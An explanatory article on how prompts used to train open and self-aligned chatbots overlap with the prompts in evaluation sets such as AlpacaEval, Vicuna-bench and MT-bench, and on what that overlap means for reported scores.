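# Overlap between training prompt pools and chatbot evaluation sets

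## Prompts in training and prompts in testing

A prompt is whatever a user types to a chatbot, such as a question, an instruction, or a paragraph to shorten. Developers train a model on one collection of prompts, the training prompt pool, and later compare the finished model with other models on a fixed list, the evaluation set. In 2023 several research groups trained open chatbots on prompts from public collections such as ShareGPT and OpenAssistant, then reported scores on tests partly assembled from the same collections. Such a score may show that the model has become a better assistant, but it may also reflect training on the kind of request the test contains. The difference matters most for chatbots described as "self-aligned", because their developers offer the score as evidence that a good assistant can be built with very little human help.

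### How training uses prompts

A language model starts out as a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions. Fine-tuning makes an assistant of it. In the supervised form, developers collect pairs of prompts and good answers and adjust the model until it gives those answers a high probability. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, a comparison of twelve public training sets, write the quantity that training drives down as follows (in slightly condensed form):

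$$L = -\sum_{t_j \in Y} \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

Here $Y$ is the set of tokens in the answer, and $p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$ is the probability the model gives to a token given everything before it, including the prompt. Prompt tokens supply context but add nothing to the sum, so the model learns to answer such requests without being trained to write them. In a longer conversation, each assistant turn counts as an answer, and everything before it counts as its prompt.

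Reinforcement learning can do without the answers. Developers supply a prompt, the model writes a reply, and a second model, the reward model, grades it. An algorithm then shifts the first model towards replies that earn high grades. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *SALMON*, define the data for this stage as a bare set of prompts, $D_{RL} = \{x\}$, and the aim as making this average as large as possible:

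$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{RL},\; y \sim \pi(y|x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \cdot D_{KL}\big(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi^{INIT}(y|x)\big) \right]$$

The grade is $r(x,y)$. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes the model for drifting too far from its state at the start of the stage. The reward model must also be trained, usually on pairs of replies in which a person or another model has labeled the better one.

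Prompts with no answers or preferences attached can make up a large share of training data. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a test bed for training methods, set aside 10,000 prompts with answers for supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 prompts for collecting preferences between replies, and 20,000 prompts with nothing attached for algorithms such as PPO, then the most common reinforcement-learning method.

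### Self-alignment

Self-alignment is training in which the model itself writes or grades most of the answers, guided by a few human examples or written principles. Its appeal is that it saves human labour. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) report in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* that their chatbot Dromedary used fewer than 300 lines of human input: 195 prompts, 16 principles and 5 worked examples. They compare this with 77,000 annotations for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. For Dromedary-2, the chatbot in the SALMON paper, Sun and colleagues count six demonstrations and no preference annotations, though they first trained its reward model on 160,000 human preferences from an existing public dataset. They count 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 preferences for Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat.

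These counts cover answers and judgements but leave out most prompts. Dromedary-2 was trained on what its developers called "prompt datasets", which had no responses, and a large share of the prompts came from ShareGPT, OpenAssistant and Dolly. People had written those prompts, even if nobody on the project had to answer them.

A developer who takes prompts from a public pool and has the model write the replies still avoids the harder part of the work. OpenAssistant relied on volunteers, and writing opening prompts was so popular that the project rationed the task by lottery. It offered extra points for writing replies, which often required outside research. However, the developer's choice of pool still determines what the model is trained on.

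A model can also generate its own prompts, as the first Dromedary did, but it still needs seed data, the small set of human-written examples from which a self-alignment method starts. Dromedary's seed data included 175 hand-written instructions, which the base model imitated and varied, and 20 further prompts that steered it towards particular kinds of question. The human contribution is much smaller than a pool of 90,000 ShareGPT prompts, but the generated prompts still depend on somebody's idea of a typical request.

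### ShareGPT, OpenAssistant and Dolly

Steven Tey and Dom Eccleston launched ShareGPT in December 2022 as a browser extension that turned a ChatGPT conversation into a public link. They did not design it as a research dataset, and they invited users to "share your wildest ChatGPT conversations", as quoted in *New ShareGPT Tool Turns ChatGPT Conversations into Sharable Links*. The prompts therefore came from early ChatGPT users, and the replies from ChatGPT. According to *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024), the extension gathered more than 400,000 conversations, and 90,000 of them were released as a dataset before the site closed its API.

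ShareGPT data exists in several versions, so two papers that both name it as a source may have trained on different selections, which makes any later search for shared prompts harder. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the announcement of the best-known chatbot built on the site's data, describes a set of about 70,000 conversations that its makers had no plan to release. Other groups used copies on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) used two of these, one of 52,000 conversations retrieved in April 2023 and one of 92,000 retrieved in June. The second contains the first. Wang and colleagues used an attempted reproduction of the Vicuna data and cut long conversations into blocks, which gave them 168,864 training examples.

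OpenAssistant Conversations was an effort to give researchers an open alternative to large companies' private data. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 volunteers took part, knowing that they were contributing to a public dataset. They wrote as both user and assistant. The dataset contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages, 91,829 of them on the user's side, arranged in 66,497 branching conversations, or "trees". Only 10,968 trees are complete, and another 52,159 consist of an opening prompt that was still waiting to be selected by lottery. The organisers released everything under a permissive licence, including a version with only the opening prompts, which is convenient for anyone who wants requests without answers.

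The third collection, Dolly-15k, came from the software firm Databricks, which asked its 5,000 employees in spring 2023 to write training examples (Tech Brew, *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data*, 2023). Databricks says thousands of employees produced more than 15,000 records, in categories such as brainstorming, classification and summarization. They wrote both the requests and the answers in English, and the licence allows commercial use.

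None of these groups is a cross-section of the people who use chatbots, and each wrote prompts in its own way. ShareGPT users shared the chats they thought worth showing to others. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, left ShareGPT out of its comparison because it was too unlike the other collections of chats. Of the 270 OpenAssistant volunteers who answered a survey, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. A small number of very active contributors wrote a significant part of the OpenAssistant data. Employees of a single technology company wrote Dolly's prompts, working from a list of task types.

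### Scores from an LLM judge

A request for a poem or career advice has no single correct answer. Human raters can compare replies, but they are slow and costly, so most developers of open chatbots use an LLM judge, a language model that scores answers or picks the better of two.

When the judge picks between answers, the usual summary is the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the judge prefers the model's answer to that of a fixed reference model. A model that the judge considers as good as the reference would score 50%. Dubois and colleagues used OpenAI's Davinci003 as the reference and an evaluation set of 805 prompts, which later became AlpacaEval. Reinforcement learning raised the win rate of their 7-billion-parameter model from 44% to 55%, or from roughly 354 wins to roughly 443.

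The alternative is to score each answer from 1 to 10. LMSYS had GPT-4 do this for 80 questions, always showing it two chatbots' answers side by side. Vicuna's scores totaled 638 and ChatGPT's 693, or averages of about 8.0 and 8.7. Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's, which was the basis for the claim that Vicuna had reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. But such scores can depend on which chatbot is used for comparison. When Vicuna was paired with the weaker chatbot Alpaca, its total on the same questions was 704. LMSYS called the exercise "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics.

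MT-bench, a later test from the same group, has a follow-up to each question, and its main score is the average over both turns. Dromedary-2 scored 7.77 on first turns and 6.96 on second turns, and its developers reported the average, 7.37.

### Shared prompts and shared sources

Training and test material can coincide in two ways, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for the other.

Instance-level overlap means that a test prompt, or a close rewording of it, is also in the training pool. Suppose the pool contains "Write a cover letter for a junior accountant applying to a small firm" and the evaluation set contains "Draft a cover letter for an entry-level accountant who wants to join a small company". A model trained on the first prompt has in effect been trained on the second. With enough care, a developer can find and delete such pairs.

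Same-source overlap means that the training and test prompts differ but come from the same collection, the same writers or the same population of users. For example, one OpenAssistant volunteer might write "Write a short poem about Linux in the style of Edgar Allan Poe", which goes into training, and another might write "Explain recursion to me as if you were a pirate", which goes into the test. Deleting duplicates would leave both prompts in place. Yet both ask for a computing topic in a playful style, and a model trained on thousands of requests from these volunteers will have seen many like them. Collections with different names can also share a source. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) describes two collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M from 2023 and Arena Human Preference 140K from 2025, that both hold conversations from visitors to comparison services of the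 Chatbot Arena type.

Machine-learning textbooks treat instance-level overlap as a mistake, but same-source overlap is close to standard practice. Researchers usually gather examples from one source, shuffle them, train on most and keep the rest for testing. The theory behind this procedure assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from a single distribution. The average score on the held-out examples is then a fair estimate of the average score on future examples from that distribution. A bank that wants to sort next month's letters from its own customers should test on held-out letters from its own customers, because letters from elsewhere would be less informative.

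The estimate is fair only for $D$. If $D$ is what OpenAssistant volunteers typed in early 2023, a held-out score measures how well the model serves people like them. Developers and readers tend to treat a chatbot score as a measure of helpfulness to everyone who might use the model, but it is good evidence of that only to the extent that the volunteers' requests resemble everyone's. To address this problem, Dubois and colleagues combined five public evaluation sets and checked that systems ranked similarly on the mixture and on real requests to a public demonstration of the Alpaca chatbot. This check is better than none, but the visitors to one research demo in 2023 were also an unusual group.

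Comparing chatbots is harder than comparing models on a textbook train-test split, where every model trains on the same data. For example, one of two hypothetical chatbots might win 60% of the time on OpenAssistant-style requests and 50% on requests from office workers, while the other does the reverse. On an even mixture, they tie at 55%. On a test with four OpenAssistant-style prompts for every office prompt, the first scores 58% and the second 52%, which would look like a clear win on a leaderboard. If the first trained on OpenAssistant prompts and the second on Dolly's, the six-point gap may reflect little more than which chatbot's training prompts the test resembles.

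Real differences between pools are far larger than six points but hard to interpret. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same 13-billion-parameter model separately on each pool, its AlpacaEval win rate was 13.7% with Dolly, 58.1% with OpenAssistant and 70.5% with ShareGPT. OpenAssistant also supplied 188 of the 805 test prompts, so a shared source may have helped the model trained on it. But the pools also differ in their answers, which average about 91 tokens in Dolly, 213 in OpenAssistant and 358 in ShareGPT. Across all their training sets, the win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of distinct tokens in a model's replies. A judge that favors long, varied answers could produce much the same ranking even if the test shared no source with any of the pools.

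## Where the questions in AlpacaEval, Vicuna-bench and MT-bench come from

OpenAssistant's 188 prompts make up a little under a quarter of AlpacaEval. The other 617 come from four more public evaluation sets, each with different writers. Dubois and colleagues combined the five in spring 2023, in these proportions:

| Source | Prompts | Share of AlpacaEval | Who wrote the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
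| Self-Instruct test set | 252 | 31.3% | Researchers |
| OpenAssistant | 188 | 23.4% | Volunteers |
| Koala test set | 156 | 19.4% | Chatbot users who had posted their queries online |
| Anthropic helpful test set | 129 | 16.0% | Crowdworkers |
| Vicuna test set | 80 | 9.9% | GPT-4 |

A copy of AlpacaEval on Hugging Face gives every prompt a number and a source label, and the numbers fall into blocks whose sizes fit these totals.

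Of the three training pools described above, only OpenAssistant is listed as a source of AlpacaEval prompts, so any link between ShareGPT and AlpacaEval must be less direct.

The sources differ in tone. Anthropic's crowdworkers asked short practical questions, such as "How do I clean my armpits?" The Self-Instruct researchers wrote small office tasks, such as creating a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews. OpenAssistant's volunteers sometimes tried to trick the chatbot, and one asked which of several elbows was wettest.

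### How Dubois and colleagues chose the mixture

Dubois and colleagues wanted a test that resembled what people actually ask. They had a log of such requests from the public Alpaca demo but could not publish it because of privacy concerns and the demo's terms of use, so they used it to guide how they combined existing public sets.

To check the result, Dubois and colleagues picked 200 prompts from the log by hand, leaving out anything with personal information, toxic or unsafe questions, and questions about the chatbot itself. They computed the win rates of 11 systems on these private prompts and on the 805 public ones, using the same simulated judges. The two sets of win rates had an r² of 0.97, so a straight line predicting one set from the other accounts for 97% of its variation. The rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the systems, was 0.90.

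This is good evidence that the mixture can stand in for the demo when the systems differ widely in quality. Simulated win rates on the public prompts ran from 11% for LLaMA 7B, a base model with no fine-tuning, to 79% for GPT-4, and almost any sensible list of prompts would rank those two correctly. The methods that Dubois and colleagues trained themselves mostly scored between 32% and 47%, and this narrower range probably explains why the rank correlation is lower. The check is also not fully independent, because the demo had guided the choice of sources. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that both sets consist of fairly simple requests with no follow-up.

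The check is much less informative about overlap. It could reveal an advantage from a shared source only if some of the 11 systems had trained on that source and others had not. Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned all of their own systems on Alpaca data, and none of those systems had trained on OpenAssistant prompts, so comparing them cannot show whether such training helps on the 188 OpenAssistant questions. The OpenAI models do not help either, because OpenAI has not published what it trained them on.

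The check is slightly more useful for the Self-Instruct questions, because Alpaca's training data grew out of the Self-Instruct project. If this connection gave Alpaca-trained systems an extra ten points on the Self-Instruct questions and nothing elsewhere, their overall win rates would rise by about three points on the public mixture and not change on the demo prompts. But win rates have a standard deviation of roughly 16 points across systems, so even with an r² of 0.97 they typically scatter about three points around the line. A ten-point advantage on nearly a third of the test could therefore go unnoticed, though a thirty-point advantage probably would not.

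In a later comparison of more models, AlpacaEval 2.0 had a rank correlation of about 0.93 with Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, according to the *AlpacaEval* documentation on PyPI. Adjusting the win rates for answer length raised the correlation to 0.98. Most of the disagreement with human voters therefore seems to come from the judge's preference for long answers, which leaves little for the choice of prompts to explain. This is evidence against a shared source rearranging the whole leaderboard, but it does not rule out a gain of a few points for one model, which is the size of difference that papers on training methods often report.

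AlpacaEval's maintainers write that its prompts may not represent real or advanced use. They say this probably makes the best closed models look closer to open ones than they are, since companies appear to have trained the closed models on more diverse data. They add that AlpacaEval still shows a larger gap between open models and OpenAI's than other leaderboards do, including LMSYS's.

### Self-Instruct: one research group, two sets of tasks

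Self-Instruct is a method for producing training data in which a language model is given a few hand-written tasks and writes similar ones, repeating the process until there are tens of thousands. Yizhong Wang, Yeganeh Kordi and colleagues introduced it in *Self-Instruct* (2022), which used 175 human-written tasks as seed data and 252 as a test set. All 252 test tasks are now in AlpacaEval.

People from the same research group wrote both the seeds and the test tasks. The paper's authors and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote the seeds, according to the paper without reference to the test tasks. For the test tasks, the team listed areas where a language model might be useful, such as email, social media, entertainment and programming, and wrote tasks for each. There is no reason to suspect that any test task is also a seed. But this is a clear case of same-source overlap,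 because a model trained on data generated from the seeds has learned one small group's idea of what a task looks like, and the same group wrote nearly a third of the full test.

*Self-Instruct* generated 82,612 records from its seeds, according to *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025). Alpaca's developers started from the same 175 seeds and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 examples, according to *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024). They evaluated Alpaca on the Self-Instruct test set, so a model trained on data from these seeds had already been tested on this set before AlpacaEval existed.

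The common origin is partly visible in the format. Many Self-Instruct tasks have two parts, a general instruction and a separate input to apply it to. One test task is to give the pros and cons of "the given decision", and the input is a remote working policy. Another is to say what people often buy together with a given product, and the input is the MacBook Air. Few people write to a chatbot like this, but Alpaca's training examples use the same two-part layout. In AlpacaFarm's version of the test, about a quarter of the 805 prompts had a separate input, and all of them came from Self-Instruct, where they made up around 200 of the 252 tasks.

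AlpacaEval's maintainers later merged the two fields into one text because, according to their documentation on PyPI, this is fairer to models whose training did not distinguish between them. The change addressed an advantage that came from a shared format rather than shared questions. It removed the most mechanical part of that advantage but left the wording unchanged. Anyone searching training data for these tasks also has to allow for both layouts.

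The Self-Instruct tasks may affect a close ranking less than you would expect from their share of the prompts. The maintainers took 80 prompts from each source and tested how well they separated pairs of models. The Self-Instruct prompts did worst, and the maintainers suggested that one could drop them from the test. If models do about equally well on these tasks, the differences between the models' overall scores come disproportionately from the other four sources, including OpenAssistant.

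### Koala and Anthropic

Koala was a chatbot from the University of California, Berkeley, released a few days after Vicuna. Its developers (Geng, Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) collected a test set of 180 queries that people had posted online, and Dubois and colleagues used 156 of them. The queries look like things people typed for their own purposes, such as a request for the fuel cost of a 14-mile journey in heavy traffic, or the words "Digital transformation project plan example".

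The Koala team checked whether its test queries, which it had found online, overlapped with its training data. That data included ShareGPT conversations, so it might already have contained some of the queries. The team discarded any query whose BLEU score against a training example exceeded 20%. BLEU measures how many short runs of words, or n-grams, two texts share. The team also removed coding and non-English queries because its human raters could not judge the answers reliably.

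That filter protects Koala's own score, but not necessarily the score of a model trained on a different copy of ShareGPT, and as the previous section described, several copies of different sizes were in circulation. Because the filter matches words, it also misses queries that ask for the same thing in other words. The Koala announcement does not name the websites that the queries came from, but people who post their chatbot queries online are much the same sort of people as those who used ShareGPT. If AlpacaEval is connected to ShareGPT, it is most likely through these queries, but this inference rests on the similarity between the two groups of users, and nobody has documented a common origin.

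The 129 Anthropic prompts in AlpacaEval are the opening messages of conversations between crowdworkers and one of Anthropic's early models. Anthropic published the conversations in 2022, split into a training set and a much smaller test set. The 129 prompts come from the test set, so a developer who trains only on the training set should avoid exact copies of them.

Two of the 129 prompts, as they appear on Hugging Face, differ by only a few words. In both, the writer likes to host guests at home, is gathering recipes, and wants to try a dish from a particular country, Georgia in one and Latvia in the other. Presumably a single crowdworker reused a template. If that worker had more than two conversations, others may well have ended up in the training part, where a model could learn from them. To keep each writer's prompts in one part, a developer would have to divide the collection by writer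 instead of at random by conversation.

### Which OpenAssistant prompts are in AlpacaEval

If the 188 OpenAssistant prompts came from the part of the dataset that developers normally train on, every model trained on OpenAssistant had seen almost a quarter of the test. If they came from a part that developers normally hold back, those models had seen only similar prompts from the same volunteers.

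The published descriptions do not settle which OpenAssistant split the prompts come from. Dubois and colleagues write that they come from the "test set", but OpenAssistant did not release one. A duplicate of the official repository on Hugging Face contains one training file and one validation file, and *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* likewise counts 84,437 training rows and 4,401 validation rows. In the conference version of the AlpacaFarm paper, this description contains the typo "evtest setaluation", as though somebody had pasted "test set" into the middle of "evaluation", which suggests that Dubois and colleagues used the terms loosely. The source labels in AlpacaEval do not help, since they assign all 805 prompts, whatever their origin, to a split called "eval".

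The number of prompts, 188, suggests more strongly that they came from the validation file, which holds about 5% of the rows. If OpenAssistant's organisers assigned whole conversation trees to one file or the other, 5% of the roughly 11,000 complete trees would give about 540 opening prompts. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* classes about 41% of the user messages as English, which lowers the estimate to about 220. This is rough, since the English share may differ for opening prompts, but 188 is close to what one would get by taking all the English opening prompts in the validation file and perhaps dropping a few. The training file should contain more than 4,000 English opening prompts, and there is no obvious reason to choose only 188 of those for a test set.

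So the 188 prompts most probably come from the validation file. All of the data is public, and anyone can check this by matching the prompts against the two files.

Even then, whether a given model saw the test prompts depends on which file its developers downloaded. The repository also offers undivided files of all messages, of finished trees and of prompts alone. The file of all messages must include the validation prompts, and the other two probably do as well. The training file excludes the 188 test prompts, but a developer who used an undivided file would probably have included them without noticing. The risk is greatest in self-alignment, for which the prompts-only file is the natural choice. Readers therefore can't tell instance-level overlap from same-source overlap if a paper's only description of its data is "We used OpenAssistant prompts."

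Exact repeats between the two files are probably uncommon. The survey started with 22,850 English user messages and kept 22,079 after removing duplicates and messages of unsuitable length, so at most 3.4% were duplicates by its criterion. Rewordings could be more frequent, and in any case the same volunteers contributed to both files.

### Vicuna-bench and MT-bench

According to LMSYS's announcement of Vicuna, the team created Vicuna-bench by choosing eight categories, including role-play, coding/math and Fermi problems (rough estimates of some large quantity), carefully prompting GPT-4 to generate questions, and selecting ten per category. The record does not support the assumption that the questions came from ShareGPT, although the same team trained Vicuna on ShareGPT conversations. All 80 questions are now in AlpacaEval.

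The questions read as if a language model wrote them. They are grammatical, self-contained and evenly phrased, and some share whole sentences. For example, a question about how many snowflakes fall in a typical winter and another about how many songs people have recorded in all of history end with the same request for a step-by-step explanation. Hardly any of the Koala queries look like this.

LMSYS used GPT-4 both to write the Vicuna-bench questions and to score the answers, which creates a different kind of overlap. Many training pools, including Alpaca's, also contain prompts that OpenAI models generated, and those prompts may resemble GPT-4's questions more than real users' requests do. If so, a model trained on generated prompts would have an advantage on Vicuna-bench over one trained on ShareGPT, the reverse of what the common assumption predicts. The effect is plausible, but Vicuna-bench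 questions make up only a tenth of AlpacaEval.

Vicuna's test questions could also have entered ShareGPT after LMSYS published them at the end of March 2023, when people were still sharing conversations there. Someone curious about the new test could have put its questions to ChatGPT and shared the result. A copy of ShareGPT made in April or June would then contain test prompts, even if none of the test's questions were taken from ShareGPT. Developers who used the later copies had more reason to search them for Vicuna's questions.

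LMSYS released MT-bench in June 2023. According to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote its 80 questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, role-play, information extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities. Each question has a follow-up, making 160 prompts in total. They chose the categories by looking at what visitors to Chatbot Arena had been asking.

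MT-bench reuses at least one older question. Its first item asks for a travel blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii, and the identical request appears among the Vicuna questions in AlpacaEval. MT-bench adds a second turn, which asks the chatbot to rewrite the post so that every sentence begins with the letter A. Training a model on Vicuna's questions would expose it to the first request, and a developer who reports scores on both MT-bench and AlpacaEval counts that request twice.

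MT-bench has a weaker connection to the 2023 training pools than AlpacaEval has. OpenAssistant's data files are dated 12 April 2023, about two months before MT-bench came out, and the copy of ShareGPT is also from April, so neither can contain questions that LMSYS wrote for MT-bench later. It is also hard to argue that the questions share a source with either collection, because they come from a handful of researchers who did not contribute to either as a group. Among large prompt collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M is the most closely related to MT-bench. It holds conversations from visitors to LMSYS's own services, but its only link to MT-bench is the choice of categories.

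If a model trained on OpenAssistant prompts improves on AlpacaEval but not on MT-bench, one possible reason is that AlpacaEval takes some of its questions from the same source. The two tests also differ in their scoring and in how much mathematics and coding they include, and these differences could also explain the result.

### The same questions in later tests

Researchers often build new evaluation sets from existing ones, so the same sources recur. In *HELM Instruct* (2024), Zhang, Mai and colleagues wanted a more informative evaluation than AlpacaEval's single verdict, so they had people and language models rate answers from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including helpfulness and conciseness. They started with what they describe as AlpacaEval's six sets of prompts and added a seventh, a collection called Best ChatGPT Prompts.

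The count of six is slightly wrong because it includes two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness, while AlpacaEval's labels show only the helpfulness one. Stanford CRFM's *Scenarios* page, part of the documentation for the wider HELM project, notes that HELM Instruct uses only the opening, human-written message of each Anthropic conversation.

In the new test, Zhang and colleagues used at most 100 prompts from each of the seven sets and averaged over the sets, so each counts for one seventh, or 14.3%. This lowers OpenAssistant's weight from 23.4% and Self-Instruct's from 31.3%, and raises Vicuna's from 9.9%. AlpacaEval's five sources still determine five sevenths of the average, so agreement between the two tests is weak evidence that a result will carry over to other kinds of request. The four models that Zhang and colleagues compared came from OpenAI, Anthropic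 and Cohere, whose training prompts are not public, so nobody outside those companies can check them for overlap.

AlpacaEval prompts are also used to test reward models. RewardBench, released in 2024, tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers to a prompt. One subset, named "alpacaeval-easy" in a copy of the data on Hugging Face, pairs answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from Alpaca. One of its prompts, a request to explain kickball, is also in AlpacaEval. Other subsets are built from MT-bench. Test questions could therefore affect a chatbot without entering its training pool. For example, a developer might choose the reward model that scores highest on RewardBench, use it to train a chatbot, and then report the chatbot's score on AlpacaEval. The influence is probably slight, but a search of the training prompts would not detect it.

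AlpacaEval has changed its scoring but kept its 805 prompts. Version 2.0, released in January 2024, replaced text-davinci-003 with GPT-4 Turbo as the reference model and also made GPT-4 Turbo the judge. In March 2024 the maintainers added the correction for length. Papers comparing training methods, such as *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), continued to report the new version together with MT-bench, often alongside Arena-Hard, a later test that takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena. It is unclear how common AlpacaEval and MT-bench remain in papers from 2026. Any paper that reports AlpacaEval 2.0 still uses the 2023 mixture of prompts, including the same 188 from OpenAssistant.

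## Which prompts the self-aligned models were trained on

Of AlpacaEval's five sources, OpenAssistant is used most often to train self-aligned chatbots. Dromedary-2, Humpback, the Self-Rewarding models and the Temporal Self-Rewarding models all used OpenAssistant prompts, and their developers then reported scores on AlpacaEval. The original Dromedary did not use OpenAssistant prompts. Researchers published all five recipes between 2023 and 2025.

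Some developers trained directly on a public pool of prompts, while others gave a model a few thousand human-written prompts and had it write more. Most recipes also need prompts to train the model that grades the answers, and some use another set to decide when to stop training.

### Prompts that a model wrote from seeds

Sun and colleagues generated almost all of Dromedary's prompts with its own base model, Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, in two batches. For the first, they used the Self-Instruct method to expand that project's 175 seed tasks into 267,597 prompts. For the second, they listed 20 types of question that a fixed model cannot answer or may well get wrong, such as questions about future events or legal matters that require expertise. LLaMA proposed topics for each type, such as water, and the researchers removed the duplicates. LLaMA then wrote another 99,121 prompts, each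 combining a type with a topic.

LLaMA then answered the prompts with the 16 principles and five worked examples in its context. Sun and colleagues discarded poor answers and fine-tuned the base model on the remaining 258,878 prompt-answer pairs. The resulting chatbot tended to be too brief, so they prompted it to write longer answers and trained the original base model on 358,777 of these. The final Dromedary was trained on nearly all of the 366,718 prompts that LLaMA had written.

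About 73% of those prompts descend from the Self-Instruct seeds, which gives Dromedary a source in common with the 252 Self-Instruct tasks in AlpacaEval.

Sun and colleagues also added 910 question-and-answer pairs, adapted from the Vicuna project, to help the chatbot identify itself correctly. The Vicuna team also produced the Vicuna test questions, but those have little in common with the identity pairs.

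Humpback's developers worked in the opposite direction and had a model write prompts to fit existing texts. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, began with 3,200 OpenAssistant pairs, each consisting of an English opening prompt and the reply that volunteers had ranked highest. The procedure had four steps:

1. They fine-tuned LLaMA on the pairs in reverse, so that it learned to predict the request from the answer.
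2. They gave this model 502,000 passages from English web pages, and it wrote a request that each passage might answer.
3. A second model, fine-tuned on the same 3,200 pairs in the usual direction, rated each new pair on a five-point scale.
4. They trained a better model on the seeds and the highest-rated pairs, had it rate everything again, and trained the final chatbot on the result.

The last selection contained 41,821 pairs. Together with the seeds, this made about 45,000 training examples, of which 7% came straight from OpenAssistant.

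The other 93% also depend partly on OpenAssistant. The first model learned what a request looks like from the volunteers' prompts, and the second learned what a good example looks like from the volunteers' pairs. The lengths give some sign of this, since the generated requests averaged 352 characters before selection and 115 after it, compared with 148 for the seeds. However, the web pages also added new material. Li and colleagues found that the seeds were requests for things like essays, scripts and stories, and that the generated requests added articles, recipes and product descriptions. The generated requests are therefore less closely tied to OpenAssistant than they would be if the model had simply written variations on the seeds.

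The Self-Rewarding models are closer to that simpler case. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 OpenAssistant pairs chosen by the Humpback recipe. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them out of five, and Yuan and colleagues trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one.

The new prompts came from a different model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. It generated each prompt from eight examples, six from the OpenAssistant seeds and two written by a model. After grading, the new prompts yielded 3,964 preference pairs for the first round and 6,942 for the second.

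Yuan and colleagues compared the generated prompts with the seed prompts by plotting both on a map that places similar texts near each other. The generated prompts fell in much the same region as the seeds. The researchers call this overlap desirable, which suits their purpose, since they wanted more prompts of the kind they already had. It also means that the generated prompts still resemble OpenAssistant's, even though no volunteer wrote them.

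### Prompts taken from public pools

For Dromedary-2, Sun and colleagues gave up generated prompts and assembled 150,000 existing ones for fine-tuning:

| Collection | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 90,000 | 60.0% |
| OpenOrca | 40,000 | 26.7% |
| Dolly | 10,000 | 6.7% |
| OpenAssistant | 10,000 | 6.7% |

The OpenOrca prompts come from T0 and FLAN, two collections of academic language tasks rephrased as instructions. For ShareGPT, Sun and colleagues used an unfiltered reproduction from Hugging Face. They kept only the user's first message from each conversation, so the training prompts match AlpacaEval's single requests better than MT-bench's two-turn questions.

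The reinforcement-learning stage used the same 150,000 prompts as fine-tuning, plus 7,500 problems from MATH, a public set of mathematics problems. Sun and colleagues usually got their best results after 100 to 200 steps. At 576 replies per step, that is at most about 115,000 replies for 157,500 prompts, so this stage had probably not yet covered the whole pool. This hardly reduces the model's exposure, since fine-tuning had already covered everything except the MATH problems.

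Sun and colleagues gave Dromedary-2 a bonus for replying in the language of the prompt, which suggests that they kept OpenAssistant's many non-English prompts. If about 41% of the OpenAssistant prompts were in English, as in the full dataset, Dromedary-2 trained on roughly 4,000 English prompts from OpenAssistant, or under 3% of its pool. AlpacaEval draws 23% of its questions from OpenAssistant. In Humpback and the Self-Rewarding models, by contrast, OpenAssistant supplied all the human-written prompts.

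Dromedary-2 had six worked examples to follow when it wrote its fine-tuning answers. Sun and colleagues took the sixth from FastChat, the code that LMSYS publishes for Vicuna, to encourage answers that open with an overview, go into detail and finish with a summary. LMSYS also created Vicuna-bench and MT-bench, and Sun and colleagues later tested Dromedary-2 on both. A comparison of prompts would not show this link, because it concerns how the model answers.

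The most recent of the five recipes mixes OpenAssistant with a larger pool. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to fix a weakness of self-rewarding. As a model improves, its worst answers become more like its best ones, so it learns less from comparing them. They used the original model's answers as the rejected ones where those scored lower, and answers from a temporary, further-trained version as the preferred ones where those scored higher.

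Wang and colleagues extracted about 5,000 English examples from the two OpenAssistant releases and merged a selection of them with high-scoring examples from UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts with graded answers. They used 5,000 of the merged examples for the initial fine-tuning and set aside the other 20,000 for the preference rounds. OpenAssistant therefore makes up at most about a fifth of the 25,000. They do not give the exact share or list the sources of UltraFeedback's prompts.

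When both releases are used, a prompt that the organisers held back from training in one could be in the training file of the other, unless they divided the two releases in the same way.

### Prompts behind the graders

The prompts used to train a grader also affect any chatbot that learns from its grades. The chatbot isn't trained to answer those prompts, but they help determine which answers earn a high grade.

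Dromedary-2's grader was a separate reward model, which Sun and colleagues trained in two steps. They first used 160,000 human preferences from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations and 160,000 preferences from Stanford's SHP dataset, which they describe as synthetic. They then had the fine-tuned chatbot write two answers to each of 9,800 opening prompts from OpenAssistant and choose between them according to written principles. They trained the reward model on those choices.

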